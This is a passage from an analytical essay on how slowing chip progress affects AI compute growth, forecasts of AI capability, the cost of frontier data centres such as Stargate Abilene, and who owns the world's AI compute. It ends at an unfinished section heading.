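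CPU performance then began to improve more slowly. On a standard benchmark, it rose 52% a year from 1985 to 2005 and 22% a year afterwards. According to the official US price index, performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 2000–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013. At 48% a year, it would grow 50-fold in a decade, and at 8% it would double.

As a result, owners kept their computers for longer, and the heaviest users moved to special chips. Both changes left less money for improving CPUs, which gave more users a reason to leave. Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to split into a "fast lane" of uses with their own chips, such as deep learning, and a "slow lane" that depends on CPUs. Thompson and Spanuth identified three kinds of use likely to end up in the slow lane:

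- work that gains little from a special chip, such as databases
- work with too few users to pay for a design, such as rare scientific calculations
- work with many small users who can't coordinate an order

Cloud companies could help small users by paying for a chip and renting it out.

### When a special chip pays

Thompson and Spanuth also worked out how many special chips a company has to make before designing one pays off. A special chip costs more than a CPU, so for the same money the user could buy a series of CPUs, each better than the last. The special chip wins if

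speed-up ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

The right-hand side is the average performance of those CPUs, relative to the first one. If CPUs improve by 8% a year, r is ln 1.08, or 0.077. T is the number of years for which the price of one special chip would keep the user supplied with CPUs:

T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (κN))

Here m is how long a user keeps a CPU, F is the fixed cost of the special chip, κ is the cost of manufacturing one chip, and N is the number made. The factor of one half comes from assuming that a CPU's share of fixed costs equals its manufacturing cost.

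They set m at four years, F at $30 million (for an older node) and κ at $50. Suppose a company makes 27,000 special chips. Each has to recover $1,111 of the fixed cost, so it costs about $1,161, compared with $100 for a CPU. For the same money, a buyer could replace a CPU every four years for 46 years, which is T. If CPUs improve by 8% a year, their average performance over that time is 9.7 times that of the first one, so a special chip that is ten times as fast as the first CPU is slightly better value. If CPUs improved by 48% a year, the company would have to make 167,000 special chips for them to be better value.

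The example also shows a weakness in the model, since nobody keeps a chip for 46 years. Epoch AI found that the last frontier AI model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. If buyers replaced special chips every four years, with a new design each time, a chip ten times as fast as a CPU would be worth buying if it cost less than ten times as much. Getting the cost that low would require making about 32,000 chips, however fast CPUs improve. Rapid CPU improvement would still threaten a special chip during the year or more it takes to design, but the model exaggerates the effect.

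The 8% figure is also doubtful, because it comes from the price index that Byrne and colleagues criticised. If CPUs improved by 22% a year instead, as the benchmark suggests, the original model's threshold would be about 74,000 chips.

The AI market has since grown far past all of these thresholds. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. At those volumes, even the estimated $542 million cost of designing a 5 nm chip is affordable, since a company that makes a million chips spends only $542 on design for each. Google and Amazon now design chips for their own data centres. Thompson and Spanuth were right that large users of deep learning would move to specialized chips and that cloud companies would rent such chips to others.

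They also expected future chips to be more specialised than GPUs, but this prediction has been less accurate. Nvidia's programmable GPUs still make up about half of all AI chips sold and two-thirds of AI computing capacity. The cycle they described has started again around these chips. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its sales pay for the next generation of GPUs and help pay for TSMC's next node. CPU designers can use that node too, so the slow lane still benefits from progress in the fast lane, though its users have to compete with AI companies for factory capacity and memory.

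### The accelerator wall

Special chips, or accelerators, may also run out of improvements. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to separate the gains that come from better transistors from those that come from better design. Using the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs, they estimated how much performance to expect from a chip's node, size, power and clock speed. They then calculated

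specialisation return = total gain / gain expected from the transistors

The clearest result came from Bitcoin mining, which repeats one fixed calculation. Between the first and the best chips built only for mining, performance per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, so better design contributed only a factor of 1.7. The one-time switch from CPUs to dedicated chips had brought a far larger gain, about 1,000-fold.

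Other mature tasks looked similar. Over six years, GPUs became four to six times faster at running video games, almost entirely because of better transistors. The best video-decoding chips were 64 times faster than the worst but used their transistors slightly less efficiently. Image-recognition networks were the exception, as better design improved their performance on reprogrammable chips up to sixfold within a few years.

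Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimated how much further each kind of chip could improve at 5 nm, which they took to be the last node. For the low estimates, they assumed that additional transistors bring diminishing returns. For the high ones, they assumed that performance keeps rising in proportion to the number of transistors.

| Task | Past gain in speed | Remaining gain in speed | Remaining gain in energy efficiency |
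|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | 64× | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| Game graphics | 16× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Image recognition | 22.5× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |
| Bitcoin mining | 600× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |

This was too pessimistic for AI. The H100 is about 100 times as fast as the P100. Denser transistors, a larger area and a faster clock account for only about a factor of ten, and better design and lower-precision numbers account for the rest. The forecast for image recognition covered only reprogrammable chips and drew on four years of data. It also treated the task as fixed, while AI developers kept changing it, mainly by accepting less precise arithmetic.

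But the basic argument is still sound. In an article for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff noted that the tasks most worth building a chip for are stable, widely used and easy to divide. Engineers also find the best designs for these tasks soonest. Now that AI can use 4-bit arithmetic, there is less room for another such gain from shortening the numbers.

*Defying Moore* makes a more optimistic case for design. It describes a 12 nm chip called Galileo, which leaves out features that AI doesn't need and sends data to the arithmetic units before they request it. In the article's simulations, Galileo outperforms both Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and its 5 nm H100. If a manufactured chip did the same, factories well behind the leading edge could produce competitive AI chips, although Nvidia has improved its designs since the H100.

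### Unconventional hardware

Some researchers hope to avoid these limits by giving up conventional electronics. Optical processors use light to multiply many numbers at once with little energy, but converting data between light and electrical signals uses up much of the saving. Reversible circuits have not scaled beyond the laboratory. Thompson and Spanuth reported in 2021 that experts thought quantum computers were at least a decade away from being able to replace ordinary ones across a broad range of tasks. They thought optical computing and carbon nanotube transistors would need much more funding to reach the market. The roughly 20 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted by late 2025 are all conventional electronic processors.

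## What slower chip progress does to forecasts of AI

Many forecasts of AI assume that computing power will keep growing about as fast as it has lately. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

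### Bigger budgets and better chips

Buyers add computing power by spending more and by getting more for each dollar:

growth in new compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Over the long run, compute per dollar has doubled every 2.5 years, or grown 1.32-fold a year. For total compute to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending therefore has to grow 1.9-fold a year (2.5 / 1.32). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that the 32-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.67 years and their price every five, so speed per dollar also grew 1.32-fold a year. For 16-bit arithmetic, it grew 1.41-fold a year.

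Since 2023, compute per dollar has grown faster, by a factor of 1.49 a year according to Epoch AI (90% confidence interval 1.36 to 1.66). The table shows how fast new capacity would grow if either source of growth slowed.

| What changes | Yearly growth, using the long-run 1.32 | Yearly growth, using the recent 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Compute per dollar stops improving | 1.9× | 1.7× |
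| Spending grows only 5% a year | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| Both | 1.05× | 1.05× |

After five years of 2.5-fold annual growth, the world would be adding 98 times as much computing power a year as it does now. At 1.9-fold growth it would be adding 25 times as much, at 1.4-fold about 5 times, and at 1.05-fold only 1.3 times.

In 2025, better chips contributed more to the growth of AI computing power than bigger budgets did. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion of spending on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a 1.6-fold rise, while the chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar. But most of that improvement came from a single switch to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and from 2023 to mid-2024 compute per dollar improved by only 6% a year. So 2025 is weak evidence that a stall in chip progress would slow the growth of computing power more than a slowdown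 in spending would.

### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Goldman Sachs (2026) estimates AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the United States. The US figure is 1.8% of GDP, and the bank expects 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, according to Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026). If US investment instead grew 1.9-fold a year while GDP grew 5% a year in current dollars, it would reach 5.9% of GDP in 2028 and 19% in 2030. Earlier technology booms typically peaked at 2–5% of GDP, according to a summary of Goldman's research by AskFuzz (2026), so AI investment growing at that rate would exceed the top of that range by 2028.

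Published projections are far lower. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026) projects that yearly spending on computing, data centres and power will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.58 trillion in 2030, with annual growth falling from 32% in 2027 to 13% in 2030. Nvidia expects $3–4 trillion a year by the end of the decade, according to Mindplex's *Nvidia CEO's $4 Trillion AI Spending Forecast Leaves Wall Street Estimates* (2026). Even that is growth of only 32–41% a year from $1 trillion in 2026. If compute per dollar keeps improving 1.32-fold a year, new capacity would grow about 1.6-fold a year on Goldman's figures and 1.8-fold on Nvidia's.

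At 1.9-fold growth, spending from 2026 to 2030 would total $26 trillion, about four times the $6.7 trillion that McKinsey projects for data centres by 2030 (reported in Fortune, 2026).

In October TrendForce raised its forecast of 2027 growth in capital spending at nine large cloud companies from 50% to 60%, which would take the total past $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Some of that money will buy no extra computing, because more expensive components are raising the price of each server rack (EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). JPMorgan also raised its estimate of AI and data-centre spending by 2030, to $5.5 trillion, according to TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026). It expects about $4.1 trillion of that to be borrowed, so how long the boom lasts depends heavily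 on lenders.

Construction also takes longer as projects grow. A company can rent a few hundred AI chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new leading-edge fab takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors wait longer to see whether the last round paid off before they fund the next. On Epoch AI's estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

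The leading AI companies show no sign of this yet. Epoch AI had extrapolated from 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's computing power. But by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Both companies can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

Growth in AI spending is likely to slow before improvement in compute per dollar does, probably before 2030. Spending can't double every year for long in an economy that grows a few percent, while better design can keep improving compute per dollar even if transistors barely shrink. Once spending growth slows, most further growth in compute has to come from better chips, so a stall in chip progress would hold it back much more.

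### What slower growth would delay

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay advances in AI. They measured those advances by time horizon, a metric from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

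In their model, the time horizon depends on the compute used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates, the model implies

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant and both rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore doubles the time the horizon takes to double.

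If growth in a company's research compute slowed in proportion to the world's new capacity, a stall in compute per dollar would lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to 10. Slowing spending growth to 5% a year would lengthen it to 20 months, and both changes together would lengthen it to 11 years.

Whitfill and colleagues instead used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. In their forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 rather than 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These dates assume that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so slower chip progress would push them back further.

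There is little evidence for the forecasting model. Within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, larger models used nearly the same algorithms with more compute, and their time horizons rose roughly as the forecasting model predicts. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, partly because Llama's developers had not increased the training data along with model size.

The model also assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster on the same hardware. OpenAI's researchers are in effect already testing that assumption, as their use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. Better software is also getting more out of existing chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year,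 while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### More researchers for each doubling

Better chips also take more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two factors:

growth rate of transistor density = number of researchers × research productivity

Doubling the density of a chip in two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, chipmakers had to double their research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace.

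Chipmakers have not kept up their earlier pace. At TSMC's recent rate, transistor density takes about six years to double. The same number of researchers, if they were as productive as before, would have doubled it in about two.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to saying that chip progress has become "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did, and it would be odd if that took no more people. This is a fair point about what researchers achieve, but AI forecasts extrapolate growth rates, which depend on how many people each doubling takes, and that number is rising.

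### Could AI do the research?

AI could supply far more research labour than chipmakers could hire. Research effort has to grow about 7% a year to offset a 6.8% yearly fall in research productivity, and the capacity to run AI agents is growing many times faster than that.

AI is also doing more real research. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution, according to Epoch AI. In chip design, Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming version of Google's AI chip.

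A computer can check a proof, a program or a circuit quickly. A new way of making transistors needs physical tests, in which wafers spend weeks in a fab before engineers can measure the result. Whitfill and colleagues describe a similar limit in AI research with a standard economic formula:

effective research = experiments^(1 − α) × labour^α

If the number of experiments stays the same, a hundredfold increase in labour raises effective research tenfold when α, the exponent on labour, is 0.5, but only 2.5-fold when α is 0.2. Nobody has measured α for AI researchers working on chipmaking, but it is probably lower for manufacturing processes than for chip design.

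New processes have also taken a long time to reach factories. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists how long six major advances took to go from first prototype to mass production. Among them, strained silicon took about 12 years, EUV lithography about 25, gate-all-around transistors about 34 and hafnium-based gate insulators about 40. Adoption could be faster than these figures suggest, because chipmakers had little reason to switch to a difficult new material while the old one still worked. Even so, anything that will be in mass production by the mid-2030s probably exists in a laboratory today.

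Factories also limit how soon AI could improve chips. Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for machines from ASML. If AI perfected a new transistor in 2027 that needed a new fab, the first large volumes would arrive in 2031 or 2032. AI is therefore likely to improve compute per dollar through chip design well before it makes transistors smaller.

### Earlier predictions of the end

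People have predicted the end of Moore's law for decades. Moore recalled in 2015 that he could never see more than a couple of chip generations ahead before some kind of wall appeared, but "those walls keep receding" (quoted in McKenzie).

| Date | Predicted barrier | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Moore expected designers to run out of wasted space on the chip | Doubling slowed from every year to about every two years; finer lines kept it going |
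| Early 2000s | Industry roadmaps had leakage exceeding switching power by 2010 | Chipmakers changed the gate insulator, adopted FinFETs and lowered voltages more slowly |
| 2012 | A consultant quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law* expected the cost per transistor to rise at 20 nm and possibly at 14 nm | It rose slightly at 20 nm, then fell until about 2019 |
| 2015 | Moore expected the size of atoms to stop shrinking within a couple of generations | Chipmakers changed the transistor's shape and shrank its gate spacing only slowly |
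| 2019 | Fuchs and Wentzlaff took 5 nm to be the last node | TSMC followed with 3 nm and 2 nm, with smaller gains in density |
| 2022 | ASML's technology chief suspected that High-NA would be the last widening of the optics | Still open; Intel began volume production with High-NA in 2026 |

Chipmakers got past the same barrier in lithography several times by moving to shorter wavelengths of light, from 436 nm to 365, 248, 193 and finally 13.5 nm. Each move made the machines more expensive, but forecasts that fabs would soon become unaffordable also proved wrong.

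This record of failed predictions gives good reason to doubt anyone who names the year progress will stop. It is weaker evidence that chipmakers will get past the next barrier, because it leaves out the barriers that held. Forecasters also expected 10 GHz processors and 450 mm wafers, and neither arrived. Chipmakers worked around the voltage limit that ended Dennard scaling but never got past it. Several barriers they did get past still left progress slower or more expensive than before.

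One useful way to forecast chip progress is to look at which technologies are ready to replace the current one. FinFETs and new insulators had been in laboratories for decades before chipmakers needed them. Stacked transistors are at that stage now, so density can probably keep rising into the 2030s. The outlook for energy use is worse, since no announced process gets below the 60-millivolt limit.

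### A forecast that leaned on hardware limits

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4% in an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. Sanders has a doctorate in semiconductor physics and worked at OpenAI.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of ten steps to reach an estimate of 0.4%. Two of the steps concern hardware. The paper gives a 16% chance that running a human-equivalent AI will cost less than $25 an hour, and a 46% chance that industry can build enough chips and power plants. If both were certain, the estimate would rise to 5.4%. It would still be low because of the other eight steps, which include inventing the algorithms, building cheap robots and avoiding war.

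The 16% combines a forecast of chip progress with a guess about how much compute a human-equivalent AI needs. For chips, they gave a 50% chance that compute per dollar would improve about tenfold from the H100's level, 40% for a hundredfold, 6% for a thousandfold and 2% for more. For the compute needed, they spread their guess evenly over ten possibilities, from 10¹⁶ operations a second or less to 10²⁵ or more. Their figures imply these chances of getting below $25 an hour:

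| Operations per second needed | Chance of costing less than $25 an hour |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less | at least 98% |
| 10¹⁷ | 48% |
| 10¹⁸ | 8% |
| 10¹⁹ | 2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | about 0% |

The average is 16%, but it would be about 25% if the several combinations that cost exactly $25 counted as successes instead of failures. The table's main result is that the chip forecast matters much less than the assumption about compute.

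Their claims about physics have held up well. They argued that the 60-millivolt limit rules out enormous gains in transistor efficiency, that nothing would replace the silicon transistor by 2043, and that most further gains would come from chip design. They thought a gain of up to a hundredfold was plausible, which is within the range that Ho and colleagues later estimated for conventional chips.

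They were too cautious about the pace of progress and especially about investment. Compute per dollar had been improving 27% a year, and they expected roughly that to continue, but since 2023 it has improved 49% a year. They called 50% yearly growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue "blistering". At that rate, revenue would have grown from $16 billion a year in early 2023 to about $70 billion by now, but in the quarter to October 2026 it was running at $430 billion a year.

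The assumption about compute is much less secure. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, counting one operation each time a synapse fires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised the estimate to between 10²⁰ and 10²¹. They multiplied by about 1,000 because researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one real neuron, and by about 100 because a neuron also computes when it does not fire.

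If AI needed 10²¹ operations a second, it could hardly become cheap on conventional chips. By one estimate, the electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour on H100s. Even if efficiency improved 200-fold, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit, it would still cost about $500 an hour.

But doing a person's job takes a different amount of computation from imitating a neuron. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted this, so they gave a wide estimate for training an AI equivalent to a human brain, from 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations. The largest training run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 1/2,000 of the bottom of that range. Models of late 2026 nevertheless contribute to original mathematics and do much of the coding for AI researchers. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year,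 depending on the task, far faster than chips have improved.

This makes the low-compute rows of the table more likely than an even spread suggests, at least for work done on a computer. It doesn't show how much compute an AI would need to do nearly every job, and no current system meets that definition.

If training turns out to need 10³⁰ operations, developers would reach that level about five years after Grok 4 with training compute growing fivefold a year, as it does now. If training compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, they would need about 23 years.

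## Who can afford a frontier AI computer

A frontier AI computer is a cluster of AI chips large enough to train or serve the most capable models of its time. The largest ones now cost tens of billions of dollars, and a common worry is that the end of cheap scaling will leave them to a few companies and states. The argument has four steps:

1. Each chip generation costs more to develop than the last.
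2. Computing therefore gets cheaper more slowly.
3. More compute then takes more money.
4. So only the best-funded organisations can stay at the frontier.

Chip development has become more expensive. But better chip design has made up for slower progress in transistors, so compute per dollar still doubles about every 2.5 years, by Epoch AI's estimate. Frontier computers have still become far more expensive, because companies keep building larger ones. The argument is therefore a poor explanation of how concentrated AI computing is today. It would be a much better description of a future in which chips stopped improving.

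### What $31 billion buys

Stargate Abilene is a data centre in Texas where OpenAI rents chips from the cloud company Oracle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts its computing power in November 2026 as equal to that of about 1.02 million H100 chips, measured by speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Its computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $31.2 billion.

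The site has eight similar buildings, each with roughly 50,000 Nvidia chips. The chips come in racks of 72, wired together to exchange data quickly. Analysts at Bernstein put the cost of one rack at $5.9 million, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Computing hardware accounts for $3.4 million of that and physical infrastructure for $2.5 million. The total comes to about $82,000 per chip, close to the $78,000 that Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene implies.

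Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, Abilene comes to about $21 billion for the computer and $10 billion for the site. The site has two substations, one of 200 megawatts and one of 1 gigawatt, and its own gas power plant. Builders began clearing the land in May 2024, the first building was running by late September 2025, and the last two probably started in November 2026.

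The true cost may be higher. The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility* cites a Financial Times report that Oracle was spending about $40 billion on chips and that the site's owners had raised another $15 billion. Nvidia's estimate of $50–60 billion per gigawatt is also higher than Epoch AI's, but Bernstein thinks Nvidia is anticipating more expensive generations of chips.

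Running such a site is expensive mainly because the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete. Epoch AI estimates that a typical 1-gigawatt AI data centre costs $8.5 billion a year to own and operate, including about $0.6 billion for electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt, Abilene costs about $7 billion a year, or roughly 80 cents an hour for each H100-equivalent, excluding profit.

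### Cheaper computing, larger computers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar improved about 1.32-fold a year. At constant performance, the cost would have fallen by about 24% a year, but it rose because builders wanted much more performance.

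In March 2025 the leading AI computer was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware. Twenty months later, Abilene had five times the computing power and about $21 billion of hardware. At Colossus's cost per unit of computing, Abilene's hardware would have cost about $36 billion, so cheaper computing saved around $15 billion, but the increase in size outweighed the saving. The comparison is rough because Pilz and colleagues expect one in ten of their cost estimates to be off by more than a factor of three.

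Growth has sped up since then. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Even if compute per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year, the cost of the largest site would have grown about 2.2-fold a year.

The largest AI data center is currently Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.48 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power capacity, according to Epoch AI. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would have cost about $47 billion. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. At the same rate, it would cost about $86 billion.

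Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends up to 2025 continued, the leading system of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware, and need 9 gigawatts of power. They thought companies could probably find the chips and the money but would struggle to get that much power in one place, and might spread training over several sites instead.

### Who owns the world's AI compute

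In Pilz and colleagues' dataset of AI supercomputers, companies owned about 40% of the computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, with the rest in mixed ownership. The dataset covers only 10–20% of global capacity, and governments publish more about their systems than companies do, so the true corporate share is probably higher.

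The public sector fell behind because it spent less, not because it paid more for the same computing. The leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of eight over six years. The largest public system in March 2025, El Capitan at a US government laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's computing power for about 9% of its cost. Pilz and colleagues note that public buyers often get larger discounts.

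More recent figures from Epoch AI count chips instead of whole systems, so they aren't directly comparable. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had around a quarter of the total, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which on Epoch AI's central estimate would make up about a third of China's total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't list governments or universities separately, so Pilz and colleagues' figures remain the best guide to their share.

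Some of the leading AI developers own almost no frontier computers, so ownership data don't fully show who can use them. The table combines Epoch AI's ownership data with its estimates of use from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
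| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

Together, these five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30% of the world total. That total was about 20 million, since Google's quarter of it was around 5 million. The remaining 70% ran everything else, including advertising systems, smaller developers' models and other companies' cloud services.

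### What the largest buyers spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have raised their capital spending plans for 2026 by at least $80 billion since January, according to figures collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
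| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for Abilene, their spending for the year would pay for about 23 such sites, though not all of it goes to AI.

A developer without that kind of money can still reach the frontier by renting, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Instead of spending $31 billion on a purchase, it can pay several billion dollars a year from its revenue and its investors' money. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's revenue reached a yearly rate of $30 billion in April 2026, up from $9 billion four months earlier. Only the best-funded organisations can therefore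 stay at the frontier, but a young company can become one of them if investors and cloud companies expect it to earn enough.

The owners also still compete with each other. Since August 2024, Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each owned the largest site at some point.

### If computing stopped getting cheaper

A stall in compute per dollar would make it more expensive to keep building larger computers. If performance kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the cost of the leading system would also have to grow 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold. Starting from Abilene's $31 billion, the leading computer would cost about $3 trillion after five years instead of $770 billion. Even the lower figure is more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta combined are investing in 2026, so growth would have to slow in either case, but it would slow sooner with a stall.

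Everyone else would lose the steady fall in price that eventually makes old frontier computers affordable. If compute per dollar doubles every D years, the time until a $1 billion system's computing power costs only $1 million is

D × log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 × D

This takes about 25 years if compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, about 50 years if it doubles every 5 years, and never happens if compute per dollar stops improving.

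| Years from now | Cost if compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years | If it doubles every 5 years | If it stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 5 | $250 million | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 10 | $63 million | $250 million | $1 billion |
| 25 | $1 million | $31 million | $1 billion |
| 50 | $1,000 | $1 million | $1 billion |

The table assumes that buyers always pay the normal price of new hardware. They might pay less in a glut and more in a shortage.

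### Wider access and higher performance

Cheaper compute helps small developers, but it also helps the large ones they are trying to catch. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a short formula for the performance p of an AI model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training, f_h gives the number of operations that money buys, and f_a gives the performance a model reaches with that many operations. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a.

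Either improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets developers build a better model on the same budget (the performance effect). The richest developers therefore keep reaching new abilities first, even as older abilities spread to other developers.

Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion on a computer, a smaller company $100 million and a research group $1 million, and their budgets stay fixed. If compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the smaller company can afford the leader's present computing power after about eight years, and the research group after 25. But after those eight years the leader can also buy ten times as much as it can now, so the smaller company can still afford only a tenth of the leader's computing power.

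If chips improved at half the pace, those waits would double to about 17 and 50 years. If compute per dollar stopped improving, the leader could no longer get a better computer without spending more, and the others could no longer reach the leader's old level just by waiting. The gap in computing power at any moment would stay the same, because a thousand times the money buys a thousand times the compute whatever the price.

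A slowdown would matter more for tasks with limited room for improvement. Computers have recognised over 99% of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so the leading developers gain little from better systems. In Pilz and colleagues' model, smaller developers catch up on such tasks because computing keeps getting cheaper while the leaders can hardly improve. If chips stopped improving, a developer with a fixed budget would need better algorithms to catch up.

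Better algorithms could greatly reduce the cost of training. Training an image-recognition model to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, at least a 200-fold drop. Even if compute per dollar had doubled every two years, it would have risen only fourfold in that time. Other studies cited by Pilz and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months.

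At that rate, the cost of a fixed level of performance would fall a thousandfold in a little under six years if chips also kept improving as usual, and in about seven and a half years if they stopped improving. A complete stall in hardware would therefore delay access to a given AI ability far less than access to a given amount of compute.

That calculation is probably too optimistic for the most advanced models. The nine-month figure comes from image recognition. Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and large developers share less than they used to. OpenAI described how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023.

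Budgets have also grown. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. That is about 22 times as much in three years, whereas compute per dollar would normally have risen only 2.3-fold. The leaders pulled ahead mostly by spending more, and they could keep doing so for a while even if chips stopped improving.

### How scarcity favours large buyers

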